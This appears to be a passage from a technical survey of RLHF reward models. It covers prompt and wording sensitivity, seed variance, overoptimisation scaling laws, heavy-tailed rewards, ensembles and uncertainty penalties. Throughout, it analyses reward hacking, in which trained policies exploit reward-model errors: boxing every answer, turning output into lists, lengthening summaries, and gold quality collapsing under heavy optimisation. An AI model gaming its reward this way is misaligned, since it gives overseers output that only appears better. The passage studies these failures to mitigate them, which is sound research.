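Chance would be 20% for the four random prompts and 25% for the three related tasks. All six models give lower scores when the prompt is plainly wrong, though Tulu 3's score drops by only 1.1 standard deviations, while the others drop by more than 3. Small changes in the prompt's meaning have much smaller effects. This is partly appropriate, since a full answer to a broad question usually answers the narrower one too. None of these tests exactly matches the colour example, where changing one word makes a right answer wrong.

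A large penalty for the wrong prompt is also less useful in training than its size suggests. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the effects separately, the match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response alone. But nearly everything a policy writes for the periodic-table prompt is about the periodic table, so most of the match effect is the same for every response and cancels, as an offset does. Training depends on whether the reward model uses the prompt to rank responses that are all on topic.

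In a more direct test, the researchers replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, such as "Please respond", and left the responses unchanged. Among HelpSteer responses to the same prompt, a human rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher when the original prompt was kept. With the fixed instruction, the corresponding difference ranged from −0.19 to 0.21, and two of the six models tended to give higher scores to responses that people had rated lower. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop, but most of what these models get right about on-topic responses seems to depend on the prompt.

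Averages for whole prompts show the same dependence. The correlation between a model's average score and the average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, but between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. Scores under the fixed instruction still clustered strongly by original prompt, with texts written for some prompts scoring higher than texts written for others, but these differences now had little to do with quality.

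The training objective affects how much a reward model uses the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared their rating-trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with Bradley–Terry ones, and both kinds ranked new pairs with about 75% accuracy. Replacing the prompt with a random wrong one lowered the rating-trained models' scores by 2.75 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.00 for the Bradley–Terry models, and the two ranges did not overlap across five seeds. As in the 2023 experiment, accuracy on ordinary pairs did not show the difference.

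### Same meaning, different wording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten leading reward models of late 2024 keep their rankings when the text changes but the correct ranking does not. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is clearly better. Some transformations insert the text into templates, for example by adding quotation marks or an instruction to ignore a passage. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

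The table shows how often two of these models, each with 8 billion parameters, ranked the better response higher before and after a change.

| Change | Skywork | URM |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and response | 91% → 92% | 87% → 86% |
| Typing errors | 91% → 87% | 85% → 84% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% |
| Better response added to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 87% → 44% |
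| Formats of right and wrong mathematical answers swapped | 95% → 73% | 98% → 91% |

A fall of 16 points in accuracy means that at least 16% of the pairs changed order, and possibly more, since pairs that went from wrong to right would offset some of the loss. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For 18 of the 28 transformations, the numeric reward model that was most accurate beforehand was no longer the most accurate afterward.

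Skywork partly relies on answer format as a shortcut for judging mathematics. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats does not change the mathematics, but it lowered Skywork's accuracy by 22 points. Some other transformations are harder to interpret. For example, Skywork's accuracy fell from 93% to 22% when every line of correct code was labelled "bad" and every line of faulty code "good", but misleading comments are themselves a flaw in code.

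Most of the transformations alter the responses as well as the prompt, so they can't show how much the prompt's wording alone matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated this effect by scoring each response under three rewordings of its prompt, and found that scores moved by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. For Skywork and URM, which appear in both studies, scores moved by 0.23 and 0.20. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two responses to the same prompt typically differ by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations on these two models, about four times as much. Some of the movement is also shared by both responses, so it doesn't change the gap between their scores. Rewording the prompt should therefore change which response scores higher only when the two scores are close, and the larger losses in reWordBench probably come mostly from rewording the responses. The two studies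 used different prompts and paraphrases, so this comparison is rough.

Reward models can be more sensitive to formatting that no user sees. Chat systems insert a marker where a response ends. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it, the penalty for pairing a response with a random wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one. URM's penalty fell from 3.25 to 0.28, so it scored a response almost as highly with the wrong prompt as with the right one. This is probably because these models compute the score at the last token and have learned to do so at that marker. A laboratory that formats its text slightly differently from the reward model's developers could therefore train against a much worse target without seeing an error message.

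### Training paraphrases to equal scores

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They had a language model paraphrase each training response and added a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the scores of the original y and the paraphrase ỹ:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here s is the human rating, and α, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the two scores must agree. The table compares the resulting model with a standard one on the four parts of RewardBench.

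| Part | Standard: original → transformed | With the added term: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases reduced the accuracy drop from transformations everywhere, including for changes other than paraphrasing. But part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On ordinary chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better accuracy on the transformed pairs and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On safety, accuracy fell for both. On the hard chat pairs, paraphrasing still lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 before.

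The modified reward model also led to somewhat better responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and in a further test they fine-tuned a model on such picks. A language model acting as judge favoured the modified reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. It still favoured them when the researchers compared only responses of nearly equal length, though in the fine-tuning test the share was then just 52%.

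The remedy used paraphrases of responses, and paraphrasing prompts did worse in early trials. It therefore does not directly address users who phrase the same request differently. The remedy would also be risky for poems, because a paraphrase of poem A could keep all ten elements in order but lose the rhyme. A reward model trained to give both versions the same score would learn to ignore rhyme.

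### Why length and style matter more on some prompts

Prompt-free features are easy to find in trained reward models. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label the texts in a public preference collection for 19 features, then compared texts that share a prompt to estimate how much each feature added to a small open reward model's score. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, with scores ranging from about −8.5 to 6.2. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the model's scores match the human choices less often. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models overvalued common words.

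An average such as 0.81 hides large differences between prompts, because a feature can affect a ranking only if the responses differ in it. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 points per word. Poems about ten elements are similar in length, so a correct one of 60 words scores 2.6 and ranks above a faulty one of 75 words, which scores 0.75. Answers to a tax question vary far more in length. A wrong one of 350 words scores 3.5 and ranks above a correct one of 100 words, which scores 3.0, even though the reward model applied the same rule to both prompts.

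Length also accounts for more of the variance in scores as the policy improves. Suppose the tax answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 120 words, half of them are correct, and length and correctness are independent. Length then accounts for 59% of the variance. Once 95% of the answers are correct, it accounts for 88%, because correctness varies less from answer to answer, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

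Real reward models show similar contrasts. For ArmoRM, one of the six reward models in the *Poolwise* study, response length accounted for about a third of the variance between prompts on HelpSteer2 and none of it on HelpSteer. The same length correction would therefore remove a substantial part of this variance on HelpSteer2 but none on HelpSteer.

Two methods from 2026 try to train reward models to separate the information that should determine the score from the information that should not. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the numerical representation of a response as the sum of two components, one from the intention behind the prompt and one from "artifacts" that are independent of the prompt. Training pushes the reward model to rely on the intention. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward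 Modeling in RLHF* (2026) encodes each prompt and response as two sets of hidden variables and computes the score from only one set. A second network tries to predict the reward from the other set, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

Any such method has difficulty separating artifacts from merits, because the same feature can be either, depending on the prompt. Rhyme, for example, is essential in the periodic-table poem and absurd in tax advice. Length is also hard to classify, since answers are often longer because they cover more. In good writing, style suits the prompt, so the assumption that the two are independent fails where scoring most requires judgement.

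### What the policy learns from each fault

Suppose the reference policy answers each colour question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise gives the answer to the other question. If the reward model scores both answers equally, training will not change those odds. The policy may become more fluent and earn higher scores, but 30% of its answers will still be wrong, and these are errors that RLHF should remove.

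A preference that ignores the prompt is worse. Suppose "red, green and blue" earns 1 point more under either prompt and β is 1. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of that answer by 2.7 under both prompts. Its success rate rises from 70% to 86% on the additive question and falls from 70% to 46% on the subtractive one. The policy's answers to the two prompts are now more uniform, but its success rates, which started equal, are 40 percentage points apart.

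When a reward model is sensitive to the prompt's wording, training can make the policy answer the same request differently depending on how it is phrased. Suppose poem A scores 1 point above poem C when the user asks for a poem, and 1 point below it when the user asks for a rhyme. A policy that starts with even odds would then ideally write A 73% of the time for the first phrasing and 27% for the second. Its average quality would not change, but a student's chance of getting the elements in the right order would depend on which word they used. In practice, one network learns from both phrasings, so the opposing updates partly cancel. Scores shifted little in the *Poolwise* rewordings, which suggests that such reversals happen only between answers that score about the same.

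Sensitivity to the wording of responses is more dangerous than sensitivity to the wording of prompts, because training changes how the policy writes responses but not how users write prompts. For example, if putting the final answer in a box raises the score whether or not the answer is right, the policy will learn to box every final answer. Its mathematics will then look more consistent but contain as many errors as before.

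## How the target changes with retraining and as the policy moves

Refitting a reward model to the same comparisons with a new random seed changes its scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted ten reward models with identical settings and used each one to score the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely.

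The ten models were less independent than this suggests, because they differ only in how they turn a shared internal representation into a score. The researchers trained one model of 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze it, and trained ten output layers of 2,048 weights each on top. Retraining the whole network for each model would probably produce more disagreement.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a rewritten version of the paper, uses pairs from RewardBench to show where the ten models' scores differ. It reports the variance across models of the preferred response's score and of the gap between the two responses' scores.

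| Pairs | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Much of the disagreement between reward models is in the prompt offset, which cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. On the reasoning pairs, a response's score typically changes by about 2.2 points from one model to another, but the gap between two responses to the same prompt changes by only 0.3. On ordinary chat, the gap changes by about 1.5 points, which multiplies or divides the predicted odds by 4.5 in a Bradley–Terry model. The Superman example therefore exaggerates how much refitting the reward model changes the training target, though the change is still considerable for chat.

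### Equal accuracy, different favourites

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs of responses, the usual test. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% for summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% for assistant dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

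Two reward models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each ranks 70% of pairs correctly, they may make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely different ones and disagree on 60% of pairs. They are also less likely to agree on the best of 16 responses than on the better of two, because the top few candidates often score so closely that a small shift changes the winner.

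Held-out pairs also resemble the training pairs, while a trained policy's responses may not. Suppose that in the annotated periodic-table poems, the ones with ten lines are also the ones that name ten elements. One seed might produce a reward model that scores poems by whether they have ten lines, and another seed a model that scores them by whether they name ten elements. Both would rank the held-out poems equally well. If the policy then wrote ten lines about hydrogen, the first model would give the poem a high score and the second a low one. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification: many reward models fit the comparisons equally well, and their differences appear only on new kinds of response.

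They also observed this during RLHF on summaries. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The reward model's random seed therefore matters more as the policy moves further from its starting point.

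### When the score itself is sampled

Generative reward models, like the ones NVIDIA and DeepSeek now use, can give the same response a different grade on a second call if they sample their reasoning, even with unchanged weights.

Suppose poem A deserves a grade one point above poem C, and each call adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one call per poem, C scores higher than A 24% of the time. Averaging four calls per poem reduces this to 8%. Always taking the most probable text would give the same grade on every call, but that grade could be wrong.

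Noise of this kind does less lasting harm in reinforcement learning than an error stored in the reward model's weights. The noise is as likely to raise a response's score as to lower it, so it averages out over many updates and mainly makes learning slower and less steady. A stored error pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Best-of-n makes only one choice, so the noise can't average out, and the choice partly favours whichever response happened to score high. GRPO magnifies the noise when a group's responses are nearly equal in quality.

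### Why optimisation finds the errors

A response's score is its quality plus an error. A policy that raises its score will usually raise both parts. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 16 responses has a score about 2.5 points above average, half from quality and half from error.

With errors like these, quality still rises with every extra sample, although the score overstates the gain. Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the annotated responses, or rare, enormous errors.

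Falls do occur. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made them measurable by replacing the human annotators with a "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled the comparisons, the researchers trained ordinary reward models on those labels, and then they optimised against the trained models while the gold model measured the result. Scores kept rising, but gold reward rose at first and then declined. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward follows the curve

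$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The whole gain is gone by the time d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence 7.4 times that at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at a divergence of 20 and vanishes at 148.

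This can also happen without a separately trained reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that fit the policy directly to preference pairs. Judged by GPT-4's preferences, these policies also improved and then got worse. The curve above fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

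### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

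$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit applies however good the data are, because a policy that must stay near the reference can't concentrate on the very best responses. The second applies however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average.

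They tested the second limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold reward grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. But log M fitted nearly as well for that model, so its data don't settle the precise form. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

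The result suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset size. Doubling the comparisons would justify about 0.7 more units of divergence. But the theory explains only why gains stall, not why they reverse. Its ideal reward model scores each response at its expected quality given the data, and optimising such a score never lowers expected quality. The theory also assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, whereas real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. This lets them learn from far fewer responses than they will have to judge, but it can also make them confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool, so no policy produced responses outside it.

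### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. It can fail if scores have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, which earlier work named "catastrophic Goodhart".

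Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above t is e^(−√t). The chance of a score above 10,000 is then e^(−100). A policy that produces such a response one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.09, because the divergence averages over the policy's own responses, and 999 in 1,000 of those are about as likely as they were under the reference policy. If the tail were e^(−t²) instead, equally rare responses would score only 10, and the same change would raise the average by 0.01.

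When reward scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an excellent average score and a small KL divergence from the original policy while its typical response is no better than before. If the extreme scores are errors, training has added a rare kind of bad answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy much more for making a nearly impossible response likely. To compute it with α = 2, divide the trained policy's probability for each response by the reference policy's, square this ratio, average it over responses sampled from the reference policy, and take the logarithm. For the policy above, the Rényi divergence is about 86, while the KL divergence is 0.09.

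The experiment raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept their sign. This left every ranking unchanged, and so accuracy on held-out pairs too, but it changed the outcome of training. Under a KL penalty, quality as measured by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The transformation made the scores heavy-tailed artificially, and the paper notes that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. The experiment therefore shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

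### Combining several reward models

If retrained reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to fool several of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of an ensemble. The simplest is the mean. The other two are more cautious:

$$r_{\min}=\min_i r_i \qquad\qquad r_{\mathrm{pen}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

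One way to combine scores from several reward models is to take the lowest. Another is to take the mean and subtract an uncertainty penalty, λ times the variance among the scores. Suppose five models score a bad poem 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a decent one 1.8. The bad poem has the higher mean, 2 to 1.8, because of the one faulty model. Its lowest score is 1 and its penalised score, with λ at 0.5, is 0. The decent poem gets 1.8 under both methods, so both rank it higher.

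Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. In some runs, they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the cautious methods still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gain.

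Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller benefit from combining reward models trained on human preference data. When a single large reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The method of combining scores mattered less than the variety among the models, and taking the minimum score was generally the worst method.

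Taking the minimum is also sensitive to the prompt offset. If one member scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do, its scores will usually be the minimum and will alone decide the ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Averaging doesn't need this term, because the members' offsets combine into one offset that is the same for every response to the prompt and so doesn't change the ranking.

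Running five reward models for every response takes a lot of compute. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one model. It works only if the models' parameters correspond to one another, which in practice means the models must start from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that earlier work on weight averaging had covered only such models, which formed the less varied kind of ensemble in their own tests.

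### Errors that every member shares

Write the score from member i as

$$r_i=q+b+e_i$$

where q is quality, b is an error common to all members and e_i is that member's own error. Averaging many members makes the e_i cancel but leaves b untouched. The variance among members doesn't contain b at all, so an uncertainty penalty can't respond to it, and the minimum includes it too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the policy: as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that is ideal for the average score, including any bias in that average.

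Suppose annotators who enjoyed poem C rarely noticed that nitrogen and oxygen were swapped. Every reward model trained on their choices will overrate C, so the models in the ensemble will show little disagreement about its score.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors after RLHF. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training with the ensemble, or with any of three of the five individual reward models, roughly half the policy's outputs were lists. Training for summary quality with the ensemble doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble's members agreed because they extrapolated in the same way from a weak association in the data. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary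 between good and bad examples but understate it far from all the examples.

This helps to explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. In their set-up, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition and even the deliberate label errors are random, so the labels don't reproduce any bias that human annotators share. The choice of evaluator matters for the same reason. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced an evaluator trained on the same preference data with a general language model, they saw more cases in which further training made responses worse.

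Measuring how unfamiliar a response is can catch some errors that agreement conceals. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. They take e, the numerical representation from which its last layer computes the score, and estimate the uncertainty as a multiple of

$$\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_j e_j e_j^{\top}$$

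where the sum runs over the responses in the preference data. The value is small for directions that the data cover well and large for those they barely touch. A policy that drifts into strange responses will raise it even if every member of an ensemble would have given them high scores. It doesn't help with poem C, because the annotators saw many poems like C and misjudged them.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues also argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic, because it amounts to assuming that the reward model overrates every uncertain response at once, and there may be no single set of last-layer weights that does this. They instead look for the one plausible set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. They prove that this is less conservative, and it outperformed standard PPO and the earlier penalties in evaluations that included human judgement. Their uncertainty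 estimate is a heuristic in practice, because the proof behind it assumes an infinitely wide network.

### Fresh comparisons

New annotations can correct a shared error if they come from people who notice it. Meta collected annotations for Llama 2 in weekly batches, so if the policy started turning everything into lists, the next batch would contain many lists and annotators could reject the pointless ones. The new data would then directly test an association that was too weak to matter in the old data.

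Fresh comparisons may also escape the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found. Their limit assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which pairs to label, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Labelling the current policy's highest-scoring responses focuses effort where errors do the most damage. But each refit brings a new seed, new offsets and somewhat different gaps, so a rise in average score between rounds may reflect the new reward model rather than a better policy. If the same annotators keep overlooking the swapped elements, more rounds will only make the reward model more confident in the same error.

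### Pulling harder where reward models disagree

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement in another way. They leave the score alone and change the price of moving away from the reference policy. Standard PPO and their variance-aware version maximise the averages of

$$\hat r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat r-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

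Here r̂ is the estimated reward, for instance the mean of ten reward models, and σ² is the variance of the estimate. The penalty for making a response more likely is therefore larger when the reward models disagree about it. The second objective changes the policy even when all scores are equal. If two responses start at 50% each and have variances of 1 and 4, the ideal policy gives the lower-variance response 74% of the time.

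The paper gives the ideal policy as proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/(βσ²)), which can't be right. Adding a prompt-specific offset to r̂ would change that policy, even though the offset adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. The correct solution first subtracts a prompt-specific constant from r̂. The new method in the rewritten paper also subtracts such a constant.

A simple example shows the intended benefit. Three arms stand for three possible responses, and the policy starts by choosing each equally often. The first arm has the lowest true reward but by far the noisiest estimate, so it sometimes looks best. Banerjee and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates and optimised a policy for each. Ignoring the noise produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time, while taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. (That would be 1.5 of the 1,000 draws,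 so the figure can't be a simple count.) The example favours the method because the uncertain arm is also the worst. If it were the best, the same caution would give up much of the possible gain.

In each of seven language-model settings, they trained 80 policies with standard PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version. They trained GPT-2 with the ten reward models described at the start of this section. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B, a language model predicted the range of people's ratings of a text's aesthetic value, and the training reward was a random number from that range. The midpoint served as the true reward.

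The variance of average reward across separately trained policies fell in every setting, by a factor of 2.5 to 9. For each policy, the researchers generated one response per prompt and averaged the rewards over all prompts. The variance of these averages combines run-to-run variance with some sampling variance, and it does not measure within-prompt variance. Eighty policies could have almost identical averages even if each wrote an excellent poem half the time and a bad one otherwise.

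Banerjee and colleagues also report risk, the share of policies whose average true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. They test each difference in risk with a one-sided test for two proportions. The last column below repeats the test with 80 policies on each side, the number confirmed in the paper's appendix.

| Policy and source of reward | Risk, standard | Risk, variance-aware | Reported p | Recomputed p |
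|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.000003 | 0.000004 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.042 | 0.24 |

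The four large differences hold up. The three small ones could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports all seven as significant. Two of the three have identical risks but different reported p-values, which suggests a mistake in the original calculation.

The improvements over the reference policy were also tiny in the six settings with sampled scores. If results are roughly normally distributed, the reported means, variances and risks imply average gains of no more than about a quarter of a point on a scale of 1 to 100. The appendix lists a learning rate for Qwen about 4,500 times smaller than GPT-2's. Unless that is a misprint, the Qwen policies hardly moved from the reference policy.

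A stronger pull towards the reference policy could explain part of the fall in variance, since policies that stay near the same starting point also stay near one another. For GPT-2, the researchers lowered β from 0.2 to 0.05 to compensate for the extra σ² factor. At the average score variance on chat pairs, 4.22, the effective weight is 0.21, so the overall pull looks similar, and the average reward was no lower than with standard PPO. They say they matched the KL divergences but don't report them. For Qwen and Mistral, both versions start from the same β, so an interval 20 points wide, which has a variance of 33, would make the initial pull 33 times as strong, although an automatic adjustment of β may have offset some of this. When the researchers narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the advantage in variance shrank from 4.5-fold to 1.8-fold, as both explanations predict.

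The weight has another problem when σ² comes from raw scores. Disagreement among the reward models about the prompt offset increases σ², even if they all agree on which response is better. On prompts like those in the reasoning pairs, the method would restrain the policy for almost no reason.

The rewritten paper drops the 80-policy experiment and tests a new method, which divides each centred score by its variance and keeps the ordinary KL penalty. Each run now uses a different one of 20 reward models, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the reward model. The researchers also compare policies within the same limits on KL divergence, which largely answers the objection about a stronger pull. With standard PPO, the risk for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 28% at the tightest limit to 64% at the loosest, while with the new method it stayed between 5% and 7%. The uncertainty penalty that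 Coste and colleagues recommend did little better than standard PPO.

These reward models were weak, averaging 58.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, which probably made retraining matter more than it would with good ones. The number of Qwen runs is also unclear: it is 20 in the text and up to 69 in a table, and a risk of 0.643 doesn't match a whole number of runs out of 20 or 69. In a more controlled test in the same paper, the researchers used 512 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and computed the exact best small update for every reward model. When the responses started with equal probabilities, taking the variance into account lowered the risk from 29% to 24%.

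## What optimisation does to the spread of quality

If the reward model stays fixed and training succeeds completely, the KL-penalised objective determines the final policy exactly. For every prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To find a response's new probability, multiply its old one by e raised to the power of its score over β, then divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective for an arbitrary policy π as

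$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Any other policy scores lower on the objective by β times its KL divergence from π*.

The four periodic-table poems start with a probability of 25% each and score 2, 1, 0 and −3. With β at 1, their probabilities end up at 66%, 24%, 9% and 0.4%. Researchers can estimate this optimum without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues took 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighted each one by e raised to its score divided by β. Gold reward grew slowly with the number of comparisons, as it did under best-of-n.

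### Mean, variance and skew

Let λ = 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the reference policy and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. If λ rises slightly, responses that score above the current mean m become more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to r − m. The average of any property f of the responses therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f,r)$$

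Putting the score itself in place of f, and then its squared distance from the mean, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)=\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[(r-m)^3\big]$$

The mean score rises at a rate equal to the variance, and the variance changes at a rate equal to the third central moment, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean. The mean, variance and third central moment are the first, second and third derivatives of log Z. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses the second derivative to measure how far apart two optimised policies are, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the same series to calculate how much to lower an uncertain score.

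The third central moment is negative when a distribution has a long tail of low scores, because cubing magnifies the largest distances from the mean. The four poems' scores have such a tail because poem D, which breaks off after six elements, scores far below the rest. The scores start with a mean of 0, a variance of 3.5 and a third central moment of −4.5. At λ = 1, the mean is 1.55 and the standard deviation has fallen from 1.87 to 0.72. The Llama 2 argument is about this kind of case, and it holds here.

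A normal distribution is symmetric, so its third central moment is zero and optimisation raises its mean without narrowing it. If scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then at λ = 1 the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is unchanged. The share of scores below −1 falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. A user who cares only about avoiding answers below −1 will see a large improvement, but the scores of two answers to the same prompt will differ as much as before.

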